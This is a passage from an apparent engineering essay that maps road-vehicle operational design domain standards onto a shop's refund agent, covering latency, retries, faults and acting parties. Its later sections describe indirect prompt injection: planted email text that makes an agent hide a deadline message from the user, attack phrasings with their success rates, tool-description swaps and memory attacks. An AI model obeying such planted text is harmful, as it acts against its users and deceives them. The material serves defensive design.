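What a tool returns also matters. In airline tasks reported in *AT-AT* (2026), a passenger's eligibility for a refund depended on comparing two times. The agent responded differently when an existing tool returned the result of that comparison directly. Rewriting the tool's description alone couldn't have supplied that result.

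### One address, different visitors

Two cars that reach a junction together find the same junction, but a web page can differ between visitors. For example, two customers who open the same "my orders" page see different lists. In Shakeri's notation, rainfall depends on time and location. The content of a resource depends on time, address and visitor, so it needs a third argument and can be written as *c*(*t*, *a*, *v*).

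In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 linked test websites that store each session's changes separately, so many agents can start from the same state and work in parallel. Every agent in effect gets its own copy of the sites at the same addresses, which has no equivalent on a public road.

The differences are harder to control on real websites. *SCAFFOLD* mentions A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a page to see which works better. Some sites also try to block automated visitors, and Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong protections against them from their benchmark. Sixteen sites in *WebFovea*'s set of 100 tasks were unreachable from the test network, though some may have been down.

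A tester at the shop's head office might therefore open the courier's tracking page without trouble, while the agent, running in a data centre, gets a puzzle designed to stop robots. The tester's result is correct but is little evidence of what the agent will encounter. Roads also treat some vehicles differently, as when a bridge has a weight limit, but the limit is the same for everyone and is posted on a sign. The ODD entry for a website has to specify the visitor's account, network and browser as well as the site's address.

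### Splitting read-only from writable resources

An obvious fix is to split the category into resources the agent can only read and resources it can write. The assumption from the road holds for read-only resources because the agent can't change them. Engineers can test the agent against several versions of a page, as Ishmam and Marino did. For writable resources, engineers should compare records before and after a task, interrupt the agent halfway through, and see what happens if it makes the same call twice.

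Fang and colleagues needed the same division when they filtered their training data. If a run included writes, they checked whether the database ended in the right state. A read-only run leaves the database unchanged however well the agent does, so for those runs they required the tool calls to match the intended ones exactly.

MCP already has labels for this purpose. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a March 2025 revision let developers mark a tool as read-only, so that the software running the agent may approve calls to it without asking the user. Other labels mark tools whose actions are irreversible, tools that are safe to retry after a failure, and tools that reach outside services, for example by sending email. These extra labels are useful because writes differ so much. The refund agent can easily correct a mistyped order note, but it may not be able to recover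 a £60 refund.

These labels are only hints, and a careless developer can get them wrong. The division also depends on the agent, whereas a bridge is scenery for every vehicle. The refund policy is read-only for the refund agent but would be writable for an agent that drafts policies.

More importantly, the split covers only changes that the agent itself makes, not redesigns or pages that differ between visitors. The courier's website is read-only for the refund agent, but it is also the resource most likely to change without the shop's knowledge. A read-only resource can even change during a task, because someone else may be writing to it.

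### The refund agent's four resources

The first four items in the refund example all have addresses, so the sorting procedure puts them under scenery.

| Item | Type | What the ODD should record |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Writable | Its structure, and what else writes to it |
| Courier's tracking website | Read-only | The date of the last test, and the account and network the agent uses |
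| Refund policy document | Read-only | The version in force |
| Payments interface | Writable | Its description and inputs, and whether a repeated call pays twice |

The payments interface fits least well as scenery. It has a fixed address, but it is more like the button that raises a bridge than the bridge itself, because the shop cares almost entirely about what happens when the agent calls it.

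On the four tests, the category does less well than it does on roads.

| Test | Result for resources as scenery |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | Mostly, although some resources contain instructions or run on a language model |
| Complete | Yes, for anything with an address |
| Stable | Yes for the heading, but often not for the content |
| Informative | Weakly, and better with the read/write split |

A website remains classified as scenery throughout a task. On roads, that classification also suggests that last month's test results still apply, because roundabouts seldom change in a month. But the courier might redesign its tracking page tomorrow, so the shop would need to rerun at least a few tests on a schedule, and again whenever the page or a tool description no longer matches the saved copy.

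## Latency, load and other background conditions as environmental conditions

Connectivity, which BSI and ISO both list under environmental conditions, is the part of the road standards that comes closest to describing software. Some vehicles rely on positioning signals or on commands from a remote dispatcher, and BSI says that for these "data quality and latency are essential". Data quality presumably means whether the message arrives complete and correct, and latency is the delay. An agent depends on both every time it calls a tool.

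BSI requires a developer to fill in the entry only if the vehicle can't drive safely without a connection. The refund agent always needs a connection because it reaches the order database, the courier and the payments interface over a network, and often its own language model too.

Connectivity is only one environmental condition, and a developer still has to decide what else to include. The 2023 catch-all clause covers almost anything that isn't scenery, so it is too broad to help with that decision.

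### Three marks of an ambient condition

Rain, fog and a weak phone signal have some things in common that carry over to software. Neither BSI nor ISO sets them out, but they give a usable definition. An ambient condition is a background quantity with three marks:

1. It has no address of its own, so an agent can't open it or call it.
2. It affects many actions at once.
3. It arises independently of the agent, as rain falls whether or not a vehicle is out in it.

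| Condition | No address? | Affects many actions? | Independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Load | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, but agents add to it |
| Latency | Partly, since each service has its own | Yes | Partly, since retries can increase it |
| Error rate | Partly, since often only one tool fails | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Rate limit | No, it belongs to a service and often to one account | Yes | The cap is, but the agent uses up the allowance |

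Only clock time has all three marks without qualification. Midnight is the same moment for every tool, and a customer's refund window can close then regardless of what the agent is doing.

### Averages and gusts

BSI asks for wind speed as both an average and a gust, and latency similarly needs both a typical value and a high one. Suppose the shop's ODD allows response times of up to five seconds, and its agents make 1,000 calls to the payments interface in ten minutes (the numbers are invented). The median response takes 0.8 seconds, but the 99th percentile is 12 seconds, so about ten calls take longer than that. The agents are comfortably inside their ODD by the median but well outside it by the 99th percentile.

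The slow calls matter more than their number suggests, because one refund involves several calls. If a refund takes five, every service is as slow as the payments interface, and slow responses occur at random, the chance of at least one response longer than 12 seconds is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%

or about one refund in twenty. Slow responses probably come in clusters, in which case fewer refunds would meet one but some would meet several.

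A latency limit also needs a stated interval, as a rainfall limit does. Suppose the shop makes 20,000 calls in a day, and 150 of them fall in the first ten minutes of a flash sale. Each of those 150 could take 20 seconds without pushing the day's 99th percentile over five seconds, because they make up only 0.75% of the day's calls.

A 99th percentile is also more lenient than BSI's gust, which is a peak value, because it excludes the slowest 1% of calls. A call that never returns may not have a recorded latency either. A better entry would require the 99th percentile to stay below five seconds in every ten-minute window, with a separate limit on unanswered calls.

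BSI tells developers to also consider combinations of conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. On a sale day, load, latency and errors are likely to rise together, and the agent is more likely to hit its rate limit. An agent that passes a separate test for each condition might still fail when they occur together.

### Retries

The way a vehicle drives doesn't affect the weather, but an agent that gets no response from an overloaded service often retries, which adds to the load.

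*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) measured how many extra tool calls agents make after a fault, using simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping with random faults in tool calls. Agents using ReAct, a simple design that alternates reasoning with action, made 1.2 extra calls per fault. Agents using Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures, made 1.8. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 calls fail, ReAct agents add 24 calls and Reflexion agents add 36. The extra reflection didn't improve recovery, since ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%).

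One agent's retries hardly matter to a large payments company, but a shop may run hundreds of copies of the same agent. If they all wait ten seconds before trying again, they will all retry at once, whereas drivers react differently from one another. The shop should limit retries, vary the waiting times, and test many copies at once, because testing one copy won't show their combined load.

Retries can also do lasting damage. If the payments interface doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the £60 went out and only the confirmation was lost, so a retry could send the money twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of failure with three simpler operations: adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. Xu recorded 96 responses from language models, then replayed them while crashing the software or dropping messages at chosen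 moments.

| Fault | Repeated actions, simple software | Repeated actions, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or duplicate request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Response lost or delayed | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The safeguards included a fixed identifier for each action, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, the identifier still prevented any repeats, but the outcome remained unclear in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action. The full safeguards also reduced throughput to about one-seventh of the simplest version's.

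These results come from one program on one machine at a time, so the exact rates won't transfer to a real shop, but the mechanism should. A few seconds of delay can leave a permanent mistake in the records, which is a good reason to set a stricter latency limit for payments than for lookups.

### One slow service or many

Latency often belongs to a particular service, which weakens the first mark. For example, the payments interface may be slow while the refund policy opens immediately. The research tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can likewise delay an agent's tool calls separately from its calls to the language model.

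Variation between web addresses alone doesn't disqualify latency as an environmental condition, because rain varies by place too. In Shakeri's notation, latency could have a value *ℓ*(*t*, *a*) at each time *t* and address *a*. The more serious difference is that distance helps predict rain but not latency. If it is pouring at one end of a street, it is probably raining at the other, but two web addresses have no distance between them from which to make such a guess. Any connection between them is usually shared software or equipment that the agent can't see.

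The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how far such a connection can reach. By several estimates, about 70% of the web uses the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, and that organisations around the world rushed to respond. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites. *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (Yaktu, 2026) reports that French ministries, the tax portal and the national weather service put up maintenance pages at the request of the country's cybersecurity agency.

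These organisations had little in common except PHP. A website's own code can be sound while the software that runs it has a flaw, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) points out. Many of the shutdowns were precautions, and Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The motive makes no difference to an agent, because a site closed as a precaution is as unavailable as one that has crashed. Some interruptions were short. Wikimedia's status page marked its maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

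The refund agent's backup may fail at the same time as the source it backs up. Suppose the courier's tracking site and a second site with the same information are each down 1% of the time. Both will be down at once 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if one shared component causes all the failures, in which case the second site never helps during an outage.

The emergency could arguably be classed as weather or as scenery. It had all three marks of an ambient condition, but its cause lay inside the sites themselves. If a road authority closed every bridge containing a faulty batch of steel, it would be changing the scenery, even if it closed them all on one morning. The most practical answer is to use both headings. Each site's entry under scenery should list the software the site depends on, if the shop can find that out, and the ambient conditions to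 test should include a simultaneous outage.

### Delays and errors in experiments

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests how agents cope with bad conditions by placing a program between the agent and the website that can alter traffic in both directions. This allowed the researchers to use existing benchmarks without changing the agents or the sites. Their "network error" combined a ten-second delay with an error page, and their "server error" returned the standard code for an internal fault. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

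| Benchmark | Success, no fault | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| REAL, 112 tasks | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% |

Under network errors, the agents mostly gave up on WebArena, taking about 3 steps per task instead of about 13. Telling the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error almost completely solved the problem on WebVoyager, helped somewhat on WebArena and didn't help on REAL. Benchmarks count giving up as failure, but it may be the right fallback for an agent that is about to send money.

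Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make a page's buttons work. Agents that controlled the browser through the program Playwright did noticeably worse when delays exceeded five seconds, while agents that used Selenium declined only beyond 30 seconds. The Selenium agents also worked on different sites, so the browser program may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer can't safely copy a latency limit from someone else's agent, even one that uses the same language model.

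Larger models aren't necessarily more tolerant of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) searched 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects for reports of failures and built a mixture of faults to match those reports. They ran two open models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished 91.1% of runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model.

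Most of these faults, however, resemble damaged scenery more than weather. About 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until somebody fixed the tool, and only about 10% concerned timing. A tool that always returns an error is a broken resource, like a collapsed bridge. Iannillo and colleagues also warn that public bug reports contain too many persistent faults, because those are easier to reproduce. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about faulty scenery than about temporary slowdowns.

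Their classification is still useful because it separates permanent faults from transient ones, which clear up without help, and intermittent ones, which come and go in bursts. Retrying after a short wait suits a transient fault but is pointless against a permanent one. An error rate of 2% can mean that a tool fails occasionally or that one tool in fifty never works, so an ODD should state how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

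Testers can also raise the fault rate gradually. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses six fault intensities from 0 to 0.5, applied at each eligible tool step. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of a fault, the task has a 41% chance of at least one. Longer tasks are more likely to encounter a fault, so a fault-rate limit that works for refunds may be too loose for an agent that makes fifty calls.

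### Clocks that keep running

Many agent benchmarks pause the simulated environment while the agent computes its next action. *ARE* (2025) introduces Gaia2, a benchmark in which time keeps passing during that computation, and contrasts it with VendingBench, where simulated time advances only when the agent acts. In Gaia2, the agent uses a simulated smartphone, and some tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent messages the user's colleagues about a cab and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Where timing matters, an action counts only if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

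Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, found that more reasoning could make an agent act too late. GPT-5 succeeded on 5.2% of the timed tasks at its minimal reasoning setting, 2.3% at low and 0% at high, although the high setting did best on nearly everything else. When Froger and colleagues excluded the time models spent generating answers, GPT-5's score at the high setting rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both models have successors, which may be faster or better at planning around deadlines.

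The delay in this experiment came from the agents. Froger and colleagues used simulated thinking times partly so that outages and rate limits at model providers wouldn't distort the results. The deadline is still an ambient condition, because it arrives regardless of what the agent does, but the agent's speed is part of its design. For instance, the refund agent might confirm at 11:58 pm that a customer qualifies until midnight, then spend three minutes deciding what to do, making the refund late even though nothing in its surroundings has gone wrong.

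Gaia2 also has a "noise" condition, in which tools fail at random, their inputs change, and irrelevant messages such as spam arrive. GPT-5 at the high setting scored highest, at 35.4%, and most models scored below 20%. Under the three headings, random failures are environmental conditions, changed tools are scenery, and the senders of messages are dynamic elements. The combined score is useful for ranking agents, but an engineer can't tell from it which kind of disturbance lowered an agent's performance.

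Agents are also poorly equipped to notice time passing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that the duration of a response depends on hardware, tool latency and network effects that don't appear in the text a language model receives. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that, in a test called TicToc, agents given timestamps still failed to consider how old their information was when deciding whether to refresh it. The harness should therefore time each call and enforce the five-second limit in code.

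### Classifying latency, the rate limit and sale-day load

Latency fits the category of environmental conditions well enough, provided the ODD has a separate entry for each important service. The agent's own retries affect latency, but so do thousands of other users, and the agent has to cope with whatever delay results.

The rate limit fits better under scenery. BSI attaches speed limits to types of road, and a cap on calls per minute similarly belongs to the payments interface. Even a limit that applies only to the shop's account has a definite place, and an engineer can look it up in advance. The entry should also state what happens when the agent exceeds the limit. Gupta distinguishes a soft limit, where the agent can try again later, from a hard one, where the service suspends the account. The allowance left at any moment doesn't fit under scenery, because it runs down as the agent works,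 like its token budget (the amount of text it may process).

Sale-day load is the hardest condition to classify. It fits better as an ambient condition than as a dynamic element, because the refund agent never deals with most of the customers who cause it. They affect the agent only by slowing the interface, and they don't react to anything it does. The customers whom the agent serves can be listed elsewhere. A developer who followed BSI's treatment of traffic density would instead put load under dynamic elements, since it consists of customers. Unlike a storm, a sale happens on a date the shop chooses, so the engineers can add capacity beforehand or send more cases to staff that day.

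| Test | Result for ambient conditions |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | Weak, because errors and delays often belong to one resource, and load consists of people |
| Complete | Yes under ISO's leftover wording, but not under the three marks |
| Stable | Mostly, although a fault in one service can spread to many |
| Informative | Yes, because most of these conditions call for measurement and a threshold |

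The category does better on the last test than resources do, because latency, load and error rates all require roughly the same work. The shop can increase them separately and together on a copy of its systems until refunds start to fail, then set the ODD's limits somewhat below that point.

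## Users, other agents and attackers as dynamic elements

On a road, dynamic elements are mostly traffic. For a software agent, they are acting parties, meaning people, programs or other agents that can change the agent's surroundings on their own initiative. Examples are the customer who wants her £60 back and the scheduled job that rewrites the shop's order records overnight. Only the "actors" in "movable objects and actors" carry over, because physical movement doesn't matter when the customer can write from anywhere.

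The category of dynamic elements works well for vehicles partly because other road users rarely give the vehicle orders, have to be present to affect it, and are easy to distinguish from the road. None of these conditions reliably holds for software agents.

### Which traffic attributes carry over

BSI describes traffic by its density, volume and flow rate, the types of agent in it, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. BSI uses "agent" to mean any road user, including an animal. It gives no units for density, volume or flow rate, although it is strict about how to measure wind. Some of these entries are more useful for software than others.

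| Entry under traffic | Counterpart for an agent | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Density | People and programs that have the same file or record open | Some, although many of them may only be reading |
| Volume | Parties that use the record in a day | Little |
| Flow rate | Changes to the record per hour | High, because the agent works from its last reading |
| Agent type | Customers, staff, scheduled programs, other companies' agents, strangers | High, because each calls for different tests |
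| Special vehicles | Parties whose requests take priority, such as the shop's fraud team | High, if the agent can confirm who they are |
| Vulnerable road users | Customers whom a mistake would hurt more than most | High, but hard to detect |

Flow rate can be turned into a limit. Suppose other parties change a record at random, *λ* times an hour on average, and the agent writes to it *t* hours after reading it. The chance that the record has changed in between is

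1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

If staff edit a shared stock spreadsheet ten times an hour and the agent takes three minutes, the chance that the spreadsheet changes while the agent is working is about 39%. For an order record that changes twice a day, it is about 0.4%. The agent should therefore read the spreadsheet again just before writing to it, regardless of how many people have it open. This calculation doesn't cover the nightly accounting job, which changes many records at a known time.

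The special vehicles category applies less well to software agents than the table suggests, because authority is easier to fake in a message than on the road. An ambulance has a siren, flashing lights and a distinctive shape, and few people drive fake ones, whereas anyone can sign an email "Fraud Team".

### Customers who instruct and act

BSI does not count the human driver or the dispatcher, the person who sends out an automated vehicle, as attributes of the ODD. Both should take the ODD's limits into account, and a dispatcher may monitor its attributes during trials. The ODD does include the radio link that carries a dispatcher's commands, under connectivity, so a developer has to describe that link.

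Separating the user from the dynamic elements is reasonable for a vehicle, because the person who chose the destination isn't also part of the traffic around it. The refund agent's customer has both roles. She is a principal, a party whose instructions the agent should follow, at least about her own order. She is also a dynamic element, because she might cancel the order, dispute the payment with her bank, or open a second chat about the same purchase while the agent is considering her case.

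Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, tested agents with customers of this kind. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, a simulated customer can only talk. In its telecom tasks, the customer also has a simulated phone with 30 functions, half of which change something, while the agent has 13 functions for the phone company's records. Barres and colleagues write the state of the shared world as

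*S*<sub>world</sub> = *S*<sub>db,agent</sub> ⊗ *S*<sub>db,user</sub>

where the two parts are the agent's database and the customer's. Neither party can fix everything alone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to ask the customer to switch it off, and then find out whether she did.

The researchers ran each of 114 telecom tasks four times and compared the results with a mode in which the agent also controlled the customer's phone. When the customer controlled the phone, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1, at 34%, and 25 points lower for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks.

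These models are more than a year old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. In the mode without a customer, the agent received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, so part of the gap may come from missing information in the customer mode rather than from shared control. The gap narrowed on longer tasks because agents did badly on them even without a customer.

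Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was an office administrator comfortable with ordinary phone settings than when it was a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. When the simulator had no description of the customer's personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. An ODD entry that reads "customers: allowed" would commit the shop to handling all of these customers.

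In *τ²-Bench* only one party acts at a time, so the customer never changes anything while the agent is halfway through a step. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) includes users who correct the agent or add constraints mid-conversation. Gaia2 comes closer still to simulating a customer who acts without waiting for a turn, because its clock keeps running.

### Principals and bystanders

A bystander can act in the agent's surroundings but has no right to instruct it. The courier's AI agent is a bystander, even if it phrases its messages as orders. Whether someone has the right to instruct the agent also depends on the subject. The customer can tell the agent which address to use but not to ignore the refund policy. The supervisor can approve a large refund but perhaps can't authorise the agent to read another customer's messages.

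An account name doesn't show who the principal is. In the simulated shop that Ritchie and colleagues used, one support ticket came from a parent whose son had bought something with a payment card he took without permission. If the son later writes to the shop from the same account, the agent will see the same name. Employees are easier to check in that simulation because its database lists each person's department and permissions.

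Not every sentence from an honest principal is an instruction to the agent. GPT-5 failed to separate information from instruction within one message when it misread Sarah Kim's remark about her account name, even though there was no attacker.

On roads, too, a dynamic element can be a source of orders. A police officer, for example, can wave a vehicle through a red light. But officers wear uniforms, use a small set of gestures, and give orders only about where and when to drive, whereas a customer's message to a software agent can be about anything.

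### Text that takes effect after its author has gone

An outsider can write something in a document that an agent acts on weeks later, whereas a cyclist must be present to swerve in front of a vehicle. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For the refund agent, this could be a sentence in an attachment that the customer forwards without reading it closely.

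Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that sequence marks any part of it as the developer's instructions. Almost any resource can therefore carry an attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and loaded script as a possible route for one. The sorting procedure classifies all of these as scenery.

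Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office and shopping tools, programming, and control of a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and text in a marketing email led the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looked ordinary to the user.

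About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk, because an attacker can try again with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though real attempts aren't independent.

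Newer models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The figure was between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies, and 9.2% for the best of them. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in programming and zero in tool use. The models may not have run under the same conditions. Claude ran with Anthropic's standard filters, which sometimes passed a request to an older model, and the others ran with whatever safeguards their public versions had.

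Results against attackers also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. By September 2026, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on the same benchmark, after Gray Swan's set had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Other parts of the test had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition behind the benchmark ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

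### What ToolHazard adds

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated workplaces to study this kind of attack. Each workplace consists of stored items, rules and tools. In the terms used here, the attacker can alter only the scenery, because they may change stored text, such as an email or a database note, but not the tools, the user's request or the agent's own instructions.

The benchmark has 87 tasks across 28 of these workplaces, with 512 tools in total and an average of more than 15 steps per task. Mou and colleagues phrased the planted instructions in six ways, and the phrasing made a large difference.

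| Model | Success of the least effective phrasing | Success of the most effective phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 43% |

Earlier benchmarks had used the least effective phrasing, so a developer who tested only with that one would have concluded that these models were nearly safe. The most effective phrasing also varied by model. Mou and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's lower maximum to weaker instruction-following. It probably doesn't reflect good defences, since the model also completed far fewer of its proper tasks.

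Besides triggering the action an attacker wants, planted text can keep an agent from finishing its proper work. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of that work without an attack but only 41.3% under one of the six attack phrasings. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 82.8% to 80.0% at worst. A shop that checked only for improper refunds would miss the customers whose cases the agent never finished.

Attacks worked better when the agent encountered them early in a task, and when they appeared near the end of a tool's output. The refund agent might therefore be safer if it read the order record and the policy before opening any attachments. However, Mou and colleagues didn't test this as a defence, and early attacks may work better simply because more of the task is left to disrupt.

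### Scenery with an author

The best defence of the three headings is to classify the text in the attachment as scenery and the outsider who wrote it as the actor. Similarly, if a vandal turns a road sign round, the sign is still scenery, though in a bad state, and the vandal is the person who interfered with it. This classification keeps every item under one heading and correctly identifies who is responsible.

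BSI's definition makes some attackers hard to classify because it covers only a single trip for a vehicle, which corresponds to a single case for the refund agent. Someone who planted text last month isn't present during the case, so the text fits under one of the headings but its author doesn't. A developer could extend the time frame to cover anyone who has ever had access to a resource, but for a public website that includes almost everybody.

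The reply is even less helpful to an engineer who has to check incoming text. The check runs when the agent opens the attachment, and it can use only the text and perhaps a sender's name, which may be false. Classing the author as an actor doesn't show whether a particular sentence is an attack. Calling the text scenery could even mislead the engineer, because developers inspect scenery in advance, but this text arrives with each new email. Planted text can also do more harm than a turned signpost. The signpost can send a vehicle down the wrong road, but an attacker can use planted text to request any action the agent's tools allow.

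The reply is more useful at the design stage, because it prompts engineers to ask who can write to each resource. Mou and colleagues make that question precise by defining an attack point as ⟨*a*, *P<sub>w</sub>*, *P<sub>r</sub>*⟩, where *a* is a field that holds free text, *P<sub>w</sub>* is the set of operations that can change it, and *P<sub>r</sub>* is the set that can read it. The field is a route for an attack only if an outsider can use an operation in *P<sub>w</sub>* and the agent uses one in *P<sub>r</sub>*. Of 51 simulated workplaces set aside for testing, 28 had a usable field that the agent would read during its tasks.

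The shop's engineers could do the same with the refund agent's resources. Only staff can edit the refund policy, and an order number is too short to hold a sentence, but anyone can put any content in delivery notes and attachments. The ODD entry for each resource should state who can write to it and whether they can write free text.

Some defences follow from that list. Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when tools returned structured data rather than free text, possibly because the structure shows where each item begins and ends. The shop could have an ordinary program extract the date and tracking number from an attachment and give the agent only those.

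Anthropic describes two further checks in its own products, one on the text an agent receives and one on the actions it attempts. The check on actions doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the agent tries to send £60 to a bank account unconnected to the order, the harness can block the payment regardless of what prompted it.

Any such defence needs testing for usefulness as well as safety, since an agent that refused every case would never fall for an attack. Mou and colleagues trained two small models with a score that covers both:

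*R*(*τ*) = *R*<sub>task</sub>(*τ*) − *R*<sub>injected</sub>(*τ*)

Here *τ* is one complete run. The first term measures how fully the agent did its proper task, and the second measures how fully it carried out the planted one. An agent that does nothing scores zero. After the full training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 18% of the time, down from 36%, and the model completed 76% of its proper work, up from 68%.

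### Tools that run on language models

A lorry looks nothing like a lamp post, but a courier's tracking website and the courier's AI agent might both return a paragraph of text. The website may even use a language model to write it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a language model produced some tools' responses and others were written beforehand, but the agent received both as tool output.

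Initiative distinguishes acting parties from resources better than intelligence does. An acting party could still change something if the refund agent did nothing. A translation tool is a resource, even if it runs on a very capable model, because it only responds when the agent calls it. The nightly accounting job is a simple script, but it starts whether or not anyone calls it, so it is an acting party. BSI similarly treats animals as traffic, so a deer counts as an actor even though it doesn't know the rules of the road. Researchers who divide an agent's surroundings into agents and artifacts make a comparable distinction.

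A tool that runs on a language model needs different tests from an ordinary one because the same call can return different responses. Mou and colleagues avoided simulating their tools with a model because this variation makes an experiment hard to repeat. One successful call is weak evidence that the next will succeed, so testers should make the same call many times.

The criterion is imperfect. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool's description changed after the tool was in use and redirected what the agent did with another tool. Whoever controlled the tool had the initiative, so this is another case of the attachment problem. Stored notes can also redirect an agent later. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through an agent's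 memory.

### Agents that deal with other agents

The courier's agent might only answer questions, which would make it look like a tool. It can also ask questions back, however, and it works for a company that may have to pay compensation for a lost kettle. The refund agent should treat it as a separate party with its own interests. (Helper agents that the refund agent starts are another matter, because the shop controls both sides.)

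There is less evidence on how well agents deal with one another than on attacks. *τ²-Bench* is relevant because its simulated customers are also agents, run on GPT-4.1 with written instructions. Barres and colleagues had people read a sample of the conversations and mark the customer's mistakes.

| Tasks | Conversations with any customer error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
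| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

These simulated customers had no reason to deceive anyone, yet they sometimes contradicted their own goals. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the phone, whose functions limited what the customer could do and see. This explanation is plausible, although the samples were small, with only 50 conversations in telecom, and the tasks differ in other ways. If it is right, the shop would do better to agree with the courier on a short list of questions and fixed answer formats than to let the two agents chat freely. The refund agent should also check any claim about delivery against the tracking page.

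An honest agent can pass on an attack as well as a mistake. Dziemian and colleagues mention earlier research on planted instructions that spread from one agent to the next. If the courier's agent has read a malicious document, its next message may pass the document's contents to the shop under the name of a company the shop trusts.

### Classifying five of the refund agent's items

| Item | Heading | What the ODD should record |
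|---|---|---|
| Customer | Dynamic element, and a principal for her own order | What she may instruct, and what she can change during the case |
| Approving supervisor | None, if BSI's rule for dispatchers applies | Working hours, response time and how the agent confirms an approval |
| Courier's AI agent | Dynamic element, and a bystander | Which questions it answers, and how to check the answers |
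| Outsider's text in an attachment | Scenery | Who could have written it, and which checks it passes through |
| Nightly accounting job | Dynamic element | When it runs and which records it changes |

The supervisor is harder to classify. BSI's rule would leave her out, but if she goes home at six, nobody can approve a £250 refund at seven. Her working hours are like the shuttle's closing time, so the 2023 wording would put them under environmental conditions, even though she herself doesn't fall under any heading.

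The nightly job is the easiest to handle because, like a train, it runs on a schedule, and the shop sets that schedule. The engineers can stop the agent from starting refunds shortly before the job begins.

| Test | Result for acting parties |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | Weak, because customers both instruct and act, and some tools resemble parties |
| Complete | No, because authors who have left and principals outside the ODD have no heading |
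| Stable | Mostly, although a party's authority can change from one request to the next |
| Informative | Partly, because principals, bystanders and attackers need different tests |

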